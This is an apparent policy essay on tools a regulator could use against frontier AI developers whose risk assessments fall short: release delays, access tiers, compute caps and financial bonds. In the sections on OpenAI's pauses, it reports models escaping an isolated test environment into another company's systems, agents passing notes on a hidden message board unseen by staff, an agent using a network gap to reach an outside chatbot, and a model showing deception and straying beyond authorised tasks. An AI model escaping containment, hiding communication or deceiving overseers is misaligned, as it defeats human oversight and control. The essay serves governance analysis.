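A developer can hold a model back at several stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Staff then usually begin using the model before customers do, and their work increasingly includes building the next model.

OpenAI's delays followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI decided that a different model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, so it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on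 the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It had never before paused development over safety, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra's hacking abilities were critical, and it had launched the model by 11 September, at most ten days later, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

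A second pause began on 20 September, after an agent training on search tasks found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported these details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

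OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, showing more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) contrasts such faults with ordinary bad answers, which a company can fix with better data and user feedback. If a model conceals its behaviour, the company may not know when it has fixed the problem, so it can't easily say how long a delay should last. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

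Anthropic took the opposite view in August. It said it needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November it had held models back at four different points:

- It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay.
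- It limited staff use of one advanced model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future ones more capable.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei would delay the release beyond January if unsatisfied with the company's progress by then.

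Amodei wants legislation that would, among other things, extend the 14-day idea to all frontier developers. If a new model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, its developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of postponement

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much these delays would slow AI down. Its model puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay at a median of two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. That is how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. The waiting periods do considerably more:

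| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

All these figures are medians of wide distributions. The six-week estimate assumes that Anthropic delays one pretraining run while the rest of its research continues, and Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The group assumes that Anthropic would keep up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress. It assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

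By these estimates, each day of the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by one to two hours, while each day of a waiting period postpones the automation of AI research by very roughly a day. This is partly because the waiting period applies again to every new model, while the pretraining delay happens once. Also, during a pretraining delay, staff and existing models can keep improving the training methods, so the run that starts in January may be better than the one that would have started in November. A waiting period keeps the newest model out of that research. The effect of a 42-day order therefore depends on which activity has to wait, and the supervisor needs to specify it.

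The AI Futures Project wants a far longer slowdown, probably lasting many years, so it has some reason to stress how little six weeks achieves. But it calls even the 14-day wait non-negligible, and the gap between its estimates makes sense.

These figures measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not the value of what a developer does with the time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to close a security gap that would have let a thief copy its model, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that first called for a slower pace, that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

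### What OpenAI did with its two weeks

OpenAI used its August pause to isolate its research computers more strictly, attack them to find gaps, and extend its monitoring. The incident on 20 September is some evidence of how well these measures worked.

Before the July break-in, OpenAI's agents had left each other notes on a hidden message board for months without staff noticing. Detection seems to have improved greatly by September, when the monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, although its August procedures required staff to pause such activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The agent had also escaped through a gap that remained after weeks of work on containment. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within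 35 seconds.

If a supervisor had ordered a two-week pause in July, OpenAI would have complied in full and the containment would still have failed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that a developer should instead take as long as it needs to meet reasonable safety standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moves in this direction by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A supervisor could likewise end a delay when the developer produces the missing evidence.

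A regulator can sometimes estimate how long a delay should last from the amount of evidence missing. Mehta's hypothetical Model X lacked 412 weighted hours of testing, or about 840 hours of an outside contractor's time. Ten testers working 40 hours a week could do that in just over two weeks, and five would need just over four. The delay therefore depends on how many testers the developer can hire, as well as on how much evidence is missing. For a fault like deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody could make even this rough estimate.

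### Delaying one developer while its rivals carry on

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With leads this short, a delay hurts the developer but gives the public only limited protection. If a supervisor holds back one model for 90 days and a rival releases an equally capable one on day 30, anyone seeking help with a cyberattack can use the rival's model, unless its safeguards are better.

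The supervisor could hold back every developer within its reach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals in September, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be hard to reach. A general delay would protect the public better, but it would no longer respond to one firm's poor risk assessment. Bank capital avoids this conflict because making one bank hold more makes its depositors safer whatever its competitors do.

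A delay's cost to the owners also depends on how much the model would have earned, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. Investors did not seem worried by Anthropic's announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that its shares were up about 8% in early trading. Investors might have reacted less well to a supervisor's order, since they could have read it as a sign of further trouble.

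### Time on the five tests

A delay can be more finely *graduated* than any of the options so far, because a supervisor can set its length to the day. It is *measurable* if the count starts from an event that an outsider can confirm, such as the end of a training run. A six-week delay from the planned release date is harder to check, because the developer sets that date and could choose an earlier one if it expected a delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The FAA's limit on Boeing had a related problem, since Boeing had slowed down anyway.

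Delay is also quite *general*, because it gives a developer time to repair a filter, tighten its security or test a model's alignment. But the supervisor has to choose the right stage to delay, since delaying a release does nothing about a danger that begins during training.

Delaying a release protects only against the model being held back, and only while the delay lasts. A capital add-on stays until the supervisor lifts it, but a fixed delay ends whether or not the developer has fixed anything. A delay also leaves earlier models in use, so a regulator with doubts about one of those would need to restrict access to it instead.

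A supervisor can end a delay immediately, but that doesn't restore any lead the developer has lost.

### From the laboratory to open weights

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A supervisor could use a slightly longer set of steps:

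| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Stop the model and block its connections |
| Limited internal use | Some staff | Watch all use and withdraw the model |
| Full internal use | Staff generally, in their ordinary work | The same, with far more activity to watch |
| Vetted access | Approved outside organisations and experts | Check users first and remove them later |
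| General release | Anyone who signs up | Filter requests and close accounts |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Almost nothing |

Anthropic and OpenAI already use most of these steps. Anthropic restricted a model to limited internal use while it strengthened its controls, and both companies have released some models to selected partners first. OpenAI offers its models' stronger abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences only to experts it has vetted, through its Daybreak and Rosalind programmes. Vetting could also help the biologists whom Anthropic's filters blocked, because a developer can relax a filter for people whose work it has checked.

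Releasing a model to fewer people makes misuse less likely, even if the developer vets them poorly. Suppose one person in a million would seriously try to use the model for an attack. A release to 500 million people would reach about 500 such people, and a release to 10,000 would probably reach none, even if the developer chose them at random.

Restricted access can also give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to help defenders find and fix security flaws before hacking abilities become widely available. If a supervisor required three months of vetted access before general release, software companies could use the model to repair their products. The benefit would depend on how quickly they did so and whether a rival developer released a similar model first.

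A regulator can narrow a release only as precisely as the developer can tell users apart. In June, a US order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 led to every user losing access, because Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality.

### California keeps Waymo off the freeways

California was more successful in narrowing an AI system's use when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. A week later, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that the cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

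In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California could remove the cars from the roads where they had gone wrong and leave the rest of the service alone, without disputing Waymo's good overall safety record or working out how much the freeway fault added to the total risk. Waymo went further and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country.

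This worked because anyone can see whether a car is on a freeway and Waymo operates every car itself. A language model's uses are harder to separate. A request to find a flaw in a piece of software may come from its owner or from a thief, and the model's answer could be the same. A supervisor would do better to restrict things that leave a clear record, such as internet access or running code. Mehta's limits on Model X's data connections and tools are an example.

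### When the riskiest users are the staff

Each step towards public release generally increases the danger of misuse, but a model that misbehaves by itself may do more harm inside the company than outside it.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Internal deployment removes much of that protection by giving the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and computing infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. An internal agent might rewrite its developer's code, which a customer's chatbot normally can't do.

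The number of users is also a poor guide here, because a few researchers running many agents can produce more activity than a small company's whole staff. OpenAI, for example, set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A supervisor would need to count running agents as well as people, and check what the agents are permitted to do.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that a rule about release could do little against this risk. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release, so banning its release would not have changed what happened in July.

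Some proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a developer could use a model for internal research. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that this would help, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to the developer's research tools and training systems. Such a rule would also expose the public to a model that the developer had barely used itself. Lorica prefers a requirement to evaluate internal models before they help develop their successors, but asks who would set the criteria, since a developer's own assessment might not be enough.

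Anthropic's 14-day wait directly addresses internal use. During the wait, the company can test the new model or use it for safety work, but not for capabilities research. Somebody still has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Lorica raises the same difficulty about bans on self-improving AI, asking, for example, whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. An outsider would need access to the company's internal records to check the answer. Anthropic has given some evaluators, including the non-profit METR, access to its models much like an employee's, which would make such checks easier.

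### Access on the five tests

Access is *graduated*, but in uneven steps. Within vetted access, a supervisor could allow 1,000 users, then 2,000, and watch what happens, much as the FAA let Boeing build a few more aircraft each month. The steps between kinds of access are much larger. Moving from vetted access to general release, for example, might multiply the number of users by 10,000 and would also remove the vetting.

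An inspector can count accounts, tools and connections, so compliance is mostly measurable. The count can be wrong if people share access, as when Anthropic's contractors obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. As with delay, there is no formula for how far to cut the number of users for a given shortfall.

Narrowing access to a model helps with a fairly wide range of problems, such as a weak filter, abilities the developer may have missed, or monitoring that can't keep up. It helps much less against theft, because a thief who copies the weights can ignore every limit on who may use the model.

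Narrowing a release is *protective* as soon as the developer applies it. Unlike a delay, it also works on models already in use, as the suspension of Fable 5 did. Part of the burden falls on legitimate users who lose the model, including people who would have used it for defence.

A developer can easily reverse changes to access at any stage up to and including general release as a closed service. It can let users back in within a day and remove them again if the evidence worsens, although by then a rival may have trained its own model on the model's answers. Publishing the weights ends this control. People who have downloaded them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't get the copies back, even if ordered to. A supervisor that doubts the risk assessment for a model whose weights will be published therefore has to act before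 publication. It could require several months of general release as a closed service first, so that faults could come to light while the developer could still withdraw the model.

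## Could limits on computing power do the job?

A supervisor could also limit how much computing power a developer uses, measured in FLOP, the unit Mehta used for the training of Model X. In theory, this is the closest match to a capital requirement, because FLOP means the same for every developer and the supervisor can set the limit at any number.

GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* explains that a model gets predictably better at its training task, such as guessing the next word of a text, as the developer uses more computing power to train it. Limiting that computing power should therefore produce a less capable model, as long as the developer's methods stay the same.

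### What the limit could apply to

The simplest limit caps the computing power used in a single training run, and the cap could be the same for every developer. A supervisor could instead base the cap on the developer's own record, for example by allowing its next model twice the computing power of the last one the supervisor approved. This keeps each step small enough that evidence about the last model is still useful for judging the next.

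A cap on total capacity would cover all the chips a developer owns or rents, much as the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's total assets. It would soon hurt the developer, because new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The supervisor wouldn't need to know what the developer does with each chip. But the developer would choose what to cut, and might cut safety testing first.

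Narrower caps avoid that problem by covering only one activity. A cap on automated AI research would limit the computing available to AI agents that run experiments to improve the next model. A cap on serving would limit the chips used to run a finished model, whether it answers customers or works as an agent. If a developer can adequately monitor only 10,000 agents, the supervisor could cap its computing at the amount needed to run that many.

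Lastly, a supervisor could set a minimum instead of a maximum by requiring the developer to use at least a certain share of its computing power for safety work.

### A planned run of 10²⁷ FLOP

Suppose a developer's last approved model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the developer wants to use 10²⁷ for the next. A run of that size is realistic for 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that Anthropic's Mythos is plausibly one of the first models big enough to make full use of 10²⁷ FLOP. The increase would be fivefold, which is about how much leading developers' training compute has grown each year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. The supervisor decides that the developer's risk report doesn't justify such a large increase, and limits the next run to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the last one.

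The limit starts to lose its effect at once, because better training methods and data keep reducing the computing needed to reach the same ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that the computing needed falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% range from two to fifty. The capped run has 2.5 times less computing than the developer planned. At that rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 2.5 in log 2.5 ÷ log 10 = 0.4 years, so in just under five months the developer could train a model as capable as the one it planned without breaking the limit.

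| Limit on the next run | FLOP | Months until it allows the planned model, if efficiency improves 2× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last model | 2 × 10²⁶ | 28 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| Twice the last model | 4 × 10²⁶ | 16 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Four times the last model | 8 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The best guess is that each halving of the limit makes it last another 3.6 months. The supervisor can therefore adjust the limit very finely, but it can't know whether a given limit will last three months or sixteen.

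Other estimates of algorithmic progress don't settle the matter. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of about three or four times a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60 times a year for matching an ability that some model already has.

A cap might slow these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements save more computing in larger runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a tiny run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer that can't make its runs larger would miss some of these savings. The same research implies a gain of only 2.23 times a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, and at that rate the limit in the example would last nearly 14 months. But Epoch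 AI points out that models improved in the year before its article without much growth in training computing, probably because of better data, which a capped developer can still buy or make.

The supervisor could keep lowering the limit to cancel out the gains. If the gains were tenfold a year, the limit would have to fall from 4 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁵ within twelve months. If they were actually only twofold, the limit would by then be five times too strict.

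The limit would not get easier on the owners over time, because rivals benefit from better methods too and can also make their runs larger. If rivals' runs keep growing fivefold a year, a developer that starts 2.5 times behind would be 12.5 times behind after a year under the same limit. The developer would therefore have more reason to fix the fault as time passed, even as the limit protected the public less. A bank's capital add-on, by contrast, protects depositors about as well in its third year as in its first.

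### The numbers in current law

AI law already refers to computing power, but uses it to decide which developers the rules cover. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a compute threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, such as reporting and testing.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission and then assess and reduce the model's risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Neither law caps how much computing power a developer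 can use. American export controls limit how many advanced chips some foreign firms can buy, but the limits depend on the buyer's country, not on the quality of its risk assessment.

A threshold that triggers a review can be crude, because the regulator can review a harmless model and take no action. Even so, these thresholds go out of date quickly. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better methods also let models below a threshold do what once required a model above it.

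For this and other reasons, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favors basing the trigger on the firm, for instance on its yearly spending on AI research or computing. This would make AI law more like bank supervision, which covers firms rather than individual loans.

### Checking what the chips did

An inspector can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, how long they ran and what fraction of their maximum speed they reached. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second would together perform 10²⁰ a second if they ran at 40% of that speed. They would reach the limit of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 46 days and 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days.

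If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's records show how many it rented and for how many days. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), whose recommendations are not official UN positions, compares this with airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking customers' identities. It adds that a verification system would need the consent of only a few companies, because few have the technology. But the cloud company's bill doesn't show how close to full speed the chips ran. A developer that reported 30% of full speed when the true figure was 40% would hide a quarter of the computing it used. A developer with its own data centres has no outside supplier keeping such records.

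Chips could keep records of the training they run. In a design that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, they would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would have to show inspectors a training history that explains the snapshots, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check that history. Simpler mechanisms are closer to use. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had built software that could indicate which country a chip is in, partly from how long its signals take to reach Nvidia's servers. The software would help find smuggled chips, but it doesn't reveal what a chip is computing.

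Outsiders can already estimate a developer's total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents public estimates of how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and serving combined. The computing used in a single training run is harder to estimate. Epoch AI worked backwards from Claude 3 Opus's test scores to estimate that its training used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this method would be useless for catching a developer that had broken a limit.

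Even with perfect records, somebody has to define a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate training data, or lost when a run failed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its use might count as training. Developers would have a reason to classify work in whatever way kept them under the limit. A cap on total capacity avoids most of these disputes, but a cap on AI research leads to more of them, because the same chips can run a research agent in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon.

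Serving a model may be easier to measure. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing each use of a model at the point of sale, and argue that existing systems for tracking computing could enforce the tax. They want the tax because automation threatens government revenue, but a regulator could use the same measurements to enforce a limit. The measurements would miss agents that a developer runs for itself, because the developer doesn't sell their work.

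### Getting round a training cap

A developer that uses more training compute than another doesn't reliably get a more capable model. Grok 4 was the largest training run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it was not markedly better than models trained with less compute, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 also used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to a title listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training. This is a good reason not to compare two developers by FLOP alone, but a weaker objection to a limit based on a developer's own last model, since the same staff using the same methods would probably have done better with more compute.

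Reasoning at run time is a more serious way around a training cap. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers and does better when given more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer under a training cap can therefore use more computing power on each answer instead. A cap on the computing power used to serve customers wouldn't fully prevent this, because the developer could serve fewer customers and let each of them use more. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that a model's abilities depend on its tools, such as web search, which require no extra training.

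Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the answers of a larger one (the teacher). An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the computing used to train the teacher. The supervisor could count the teacher's computing towards the student's total, but not if the teacher belongs to a rival who never agreed to the copying. But distillation mostly passes on abilities that some model already has, so it helps a capped developer catch up more than move ahead of everyone else.

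The hardest objection to answer is that limiting computing power may not correct the fault the supervisor found. If people can get past a misuse filter, a smaller training run next year would not fix the filter or the model behind it. In Mehta's Effective Compute-at-Risk, computing is only one of three factors, and a training cap does not change the other two. A cap on total capacity could make things worse because filters and monitoring also need computing power, so the supervisor would have to exempt them. Limits on computing power are well suited to one kind of shortfall, in which a developer's models are gaining abilities faster than it can test them.

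### Jensen's 5% line

Greg Jensen, managing chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, has proposed treating the largest holders of computing power like the largest banks. He made the proposal in an interview with the news site The Information, dated 17 September 2026 in Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen*. According to a summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源* (2026), any firm with more than about 5% of American or global AI computing would count as "systemically important". Regulators give that label to banks whose failure could bring down others, and supervise those banks more strictly. Jensen also said he could accept a ceiling on how much computing one firm may hold, which he likened to the limits some financial markets place on a single trader's position.

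OpenAI would be well above the line. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Cloud companies that own chips and rent them to developers might be above it too, depending on who counts as controlling a rented chip.

By October, Bridgewater was discussing AI policy with politicians of both American parties, HedgeCo.Net reported in *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026). Besides the 5% line, Bridgewater wanted regulators to interview AI developers' staff regularly about safety. It also suggested a 35% tax on AI use. Critics doubted that anyone could measure use accurately enough to collect the tax, which would also be a problem for a serving cap.

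The 5% line, like the thresholds in the EU and California, only determines which developers to supervise. A supervisor could adjust Jensen's ceiling to respond to a poor risk assessment, setting it at 15% of American capacity for most firms and at 12% for the firm at fault. But if the country's capacity doubled, a developer that stayed at 12% would have twice as much computing power, so a limit on its share would put it at a disadvantage to its rivals without making its models any less dangerous. A limit on the total amount of computing power it could use would be a better response to a safety problem.

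### A required share for safety

In October 2023, 24 experts including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for large AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safe and ethical use, TIME reported. A supervisor could instead require developers to devote a share of their computing power to this work, such as 20% for most developers and 25% for one whose risk assessment fell short. Like a bank's capital requirement, the amount would grow with the firm. Unlike a cap on computing power, the requirement would also direct the extra resources to fixing the shortfall.

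Deciding which computing counts as safety work is difficult, because training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and a better product. It also matters what total a percentage is calculated from. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, an amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. Fortune reported the following year that the team never received it.

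Outside checks are still at an early stage. As part of an assessment published in November 2026, the evaluator METR planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions. A developer could also meet its quota with work that finds nothing, just as it could fill Mehta's testing hours with old attacks.

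### How the limits differ on the five tests

Every version is graduated, more finely than any safeguard or restriction on access. They differ on the other four tests:

| Limit on | Measurable | General | Protective | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | Mostly, once the supervisor defines a run | Only for future abilities | For some months, then less | At once, but a new run takes months |
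| Total capacity | Yes, from chips and contracts | Fairly | Little at first | Slowly, because chips and power take time to obtain |
| Automated AI research | Only with access to internal records | Mainly for self-improvement | While the cap lasts | At once |
| Serving | For paying customers | For misuse and weak monitoring | Immediately | Within days, if the chips are still there |
| Safety work (a minimum) | Poorly | Fairly | Only if the work succeeds | At once |

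The cap on total capacity is the closest to a bank's add-on in that outsiders can check the number, but it does little about the models people are already using. A cap on serving does reduce the use of those models, and a supervisor could tighten it gradually, for example by 5% a week. But the supervisor couldn't control which uses are cut. A developer that has to turn away a tenth of its traffic will probably turn away the customers who pay least, who may not be the dangerous ones.

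## Could a bond or a cash reserve do the job?

A supervisor could also copy the bank add-on more literally by making the developer set money aside. It could choose the exact amount, check it against a bank statement and release it once the developer had fixed the fault. This requirement would be closer in form to the bank add-on than filters, delays or limits on FLOP. It is much less clear that it would protect anyone, since setting money aside doesn't stop a model from helping with a cyberattack.

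The money could take four forms, which differ mainly in who holds it and when the developer loses it:

| Form | Who holds the money | When the developer loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance bond | A public authority or trustee, or a bank that guarantees payment | If harm occurs |
| Reserve | The developer, on its own books | When it pays for harm |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer | At once, as a premium |
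| Fine | The state | After it breaks a rule |

A fine usually doesn't compensate the people the developer harmed, and it gives the developer little reason to have money ready beforehand. The other three options put money in place before anything goes wrong.

### A deposit against the worst plausible harm

The assurance bond comes from environmental economics. Costanza and Perrings argued in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990) that the usual rules for damaging activities led to legal fights and discouraged firms from looking for long-term solutions. They proposed that a firm whose plans have uncertain effects deposit money equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might do. The deposit earns interest, and the authority returns part of it whenever the firm can show that the worst case hasn't happened or would be less severe than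 estimated. If damage occurs, the deposit pays for repairs and compensation.

The firm therefore pays for uncertainty itself and has to produce the evidence to reduce it. Cornwell and Costanza (1994) point out that pollution taxes and tradable permits don't deal with the large uncertainty in most environmental problems.

Suppose an AI developer wants to release a model that might help criminals attack company networks. The developer estimates the worst plausible damage at $2 billion in its risk report, but the supervisor thinks the evidence only rules out damage above $5 billion, so the developer deposits $5 billion as a bond. If its owners could have earned 10% a year on that money and the deposit earns 4%, the bond costs them $300 million a year, or about $820,000 a day. After six months of outside testing, the supervisor accepts that the worst case is $3 billion and returns $2 billion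 with interest.

This is very close to a capital add-on. The shortfall is the $3 billion difference between the two original estimates, and the owners pay for it every day until they produce better evidence. But the supervisor's estimate of $5 billion would be largely guesswork, because current estimates of harm from cyberattacks are too imprecise to distinguish a shortfall of $2 billion from one of $10 billion.

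The deposit rule also fails for the worst risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. If the worst plausible harm is an engineered epidemic on that scale, no developer could deposit the full amount, so requiring it would effectively be a ban. A smaller bond of $5 billion would cover 0.05% of the loss.

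### The record with wells and mines

American regulators already require financial assurance from mines, oil wells, landfills, nuclear plants and ships carrying oil, according to *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001). A firm can meet the requirement by setting aside its own money or buying a guarantee from a bank, an insurer or a surety company. Boyd sees an advantage in purchased guarantees because a guarantor with its own money at risk will examine the firm closely.

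Regulators want the money in advance because firms often no longer exist when the costs come due. Boyd reports that states had spent $70 million plugging about 13,000 abandoned oil and gas wells, roughly $5,400 each, and that an estimated 57,000 still needed plugging. The federal fund for oil spills had recovered only 19% of its spending from the firms responsible. In a study of 40 medium-sized landfill firms, 37 had future obligations larger than their net worth. These figures mostly reflect cases where financial assurance was missing or too small, and Boyd concludes that the existing rules have significantly improved matters.

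More recent figures from Colorado are less encouraging. In 2022 the state announced bonding rules for oil and gas wells that it called the strongest in the country. The think tank Carbon Tracker estimated that retiring the state's wells would cost at least $6.8 billion, while the new rules were supposed to secure $1.8 billion. Another Carbon Tracker analysis found that actual financial assurance covered only 7% of the cost, and that the state was set to hold less in bonds in 2024 than it had in 2021. Carbon Tracker had expected loopholes to reduce the total, but not by that much.

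Colorado had an easier task than an AI supervisor would, because every well will eventually need plugging and engineers know roughly what that costs. Nobody knows whether a particular AI model will cause a disaster, and there is no repair price for many of the possible harms.

It also matters who holds the money. The Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency that oversees mining on public land, stopped accepting mining companies' own guarantees in 2001, after companies that had given them went bankrupt, including one that had abandoned the Summitville gold mine in Colorado. *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2017), a review by the US government's audit office, GAO, covers four kinds of energy and mining project. Of these, only surface coal mines could still rely on a company's own promise to pay by 2017. A reserve on a developer's books would have a similar weakness. If the developer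 went bankrupt, victims might have to share the reserve with every other creditor unless the law kept it separate.

*Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* suggests a way to avoid the large upfront deposit. A regulator would hold back part of the profits from a damaging use of land and return the money once the firm had finished the repairs. This wouldn't work for an AI developer that makes no profit. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, according to an estimate in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). A supervisor would have to hold back a share of revenue instead.

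### A share of token revenue

In July 2026 a former investment-bank trader who now researches explainable AI proposed just such a reserve, modelled on the Basel rules. Developers charge for many uses of their models by the token, and the reserve would be a percentage of that revenue. The percentage would rise as models became more capable and harder to verify. OpenAI projected revenue of about $13 billion for 2025, according to Trout. Treating all of that as token revenue, and the percentage as a share of one year's total, gives these amounts:

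| Kind of model | Reserve | On $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with more than 80% of its outputs formally verified | 1–3% | $130–390 million |
| General, with standard tests passed and thorough outside testing | 5–10% | $650 million–$1.3 billion |
| Highly capable, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $2.6–4.6 billion or more |

A developer that moved from the middle of the second tier to the middle of the third would need another $2.6 billion in reserve. If its owners could again earn six percentage points more elsewhere than the reserve earns, this would cost them $156 million a year, or about 3% of the more than $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. If investors in a fast-growing company expected 25% a year, the cost would be about $550 million. These amounts would grow with revenue.

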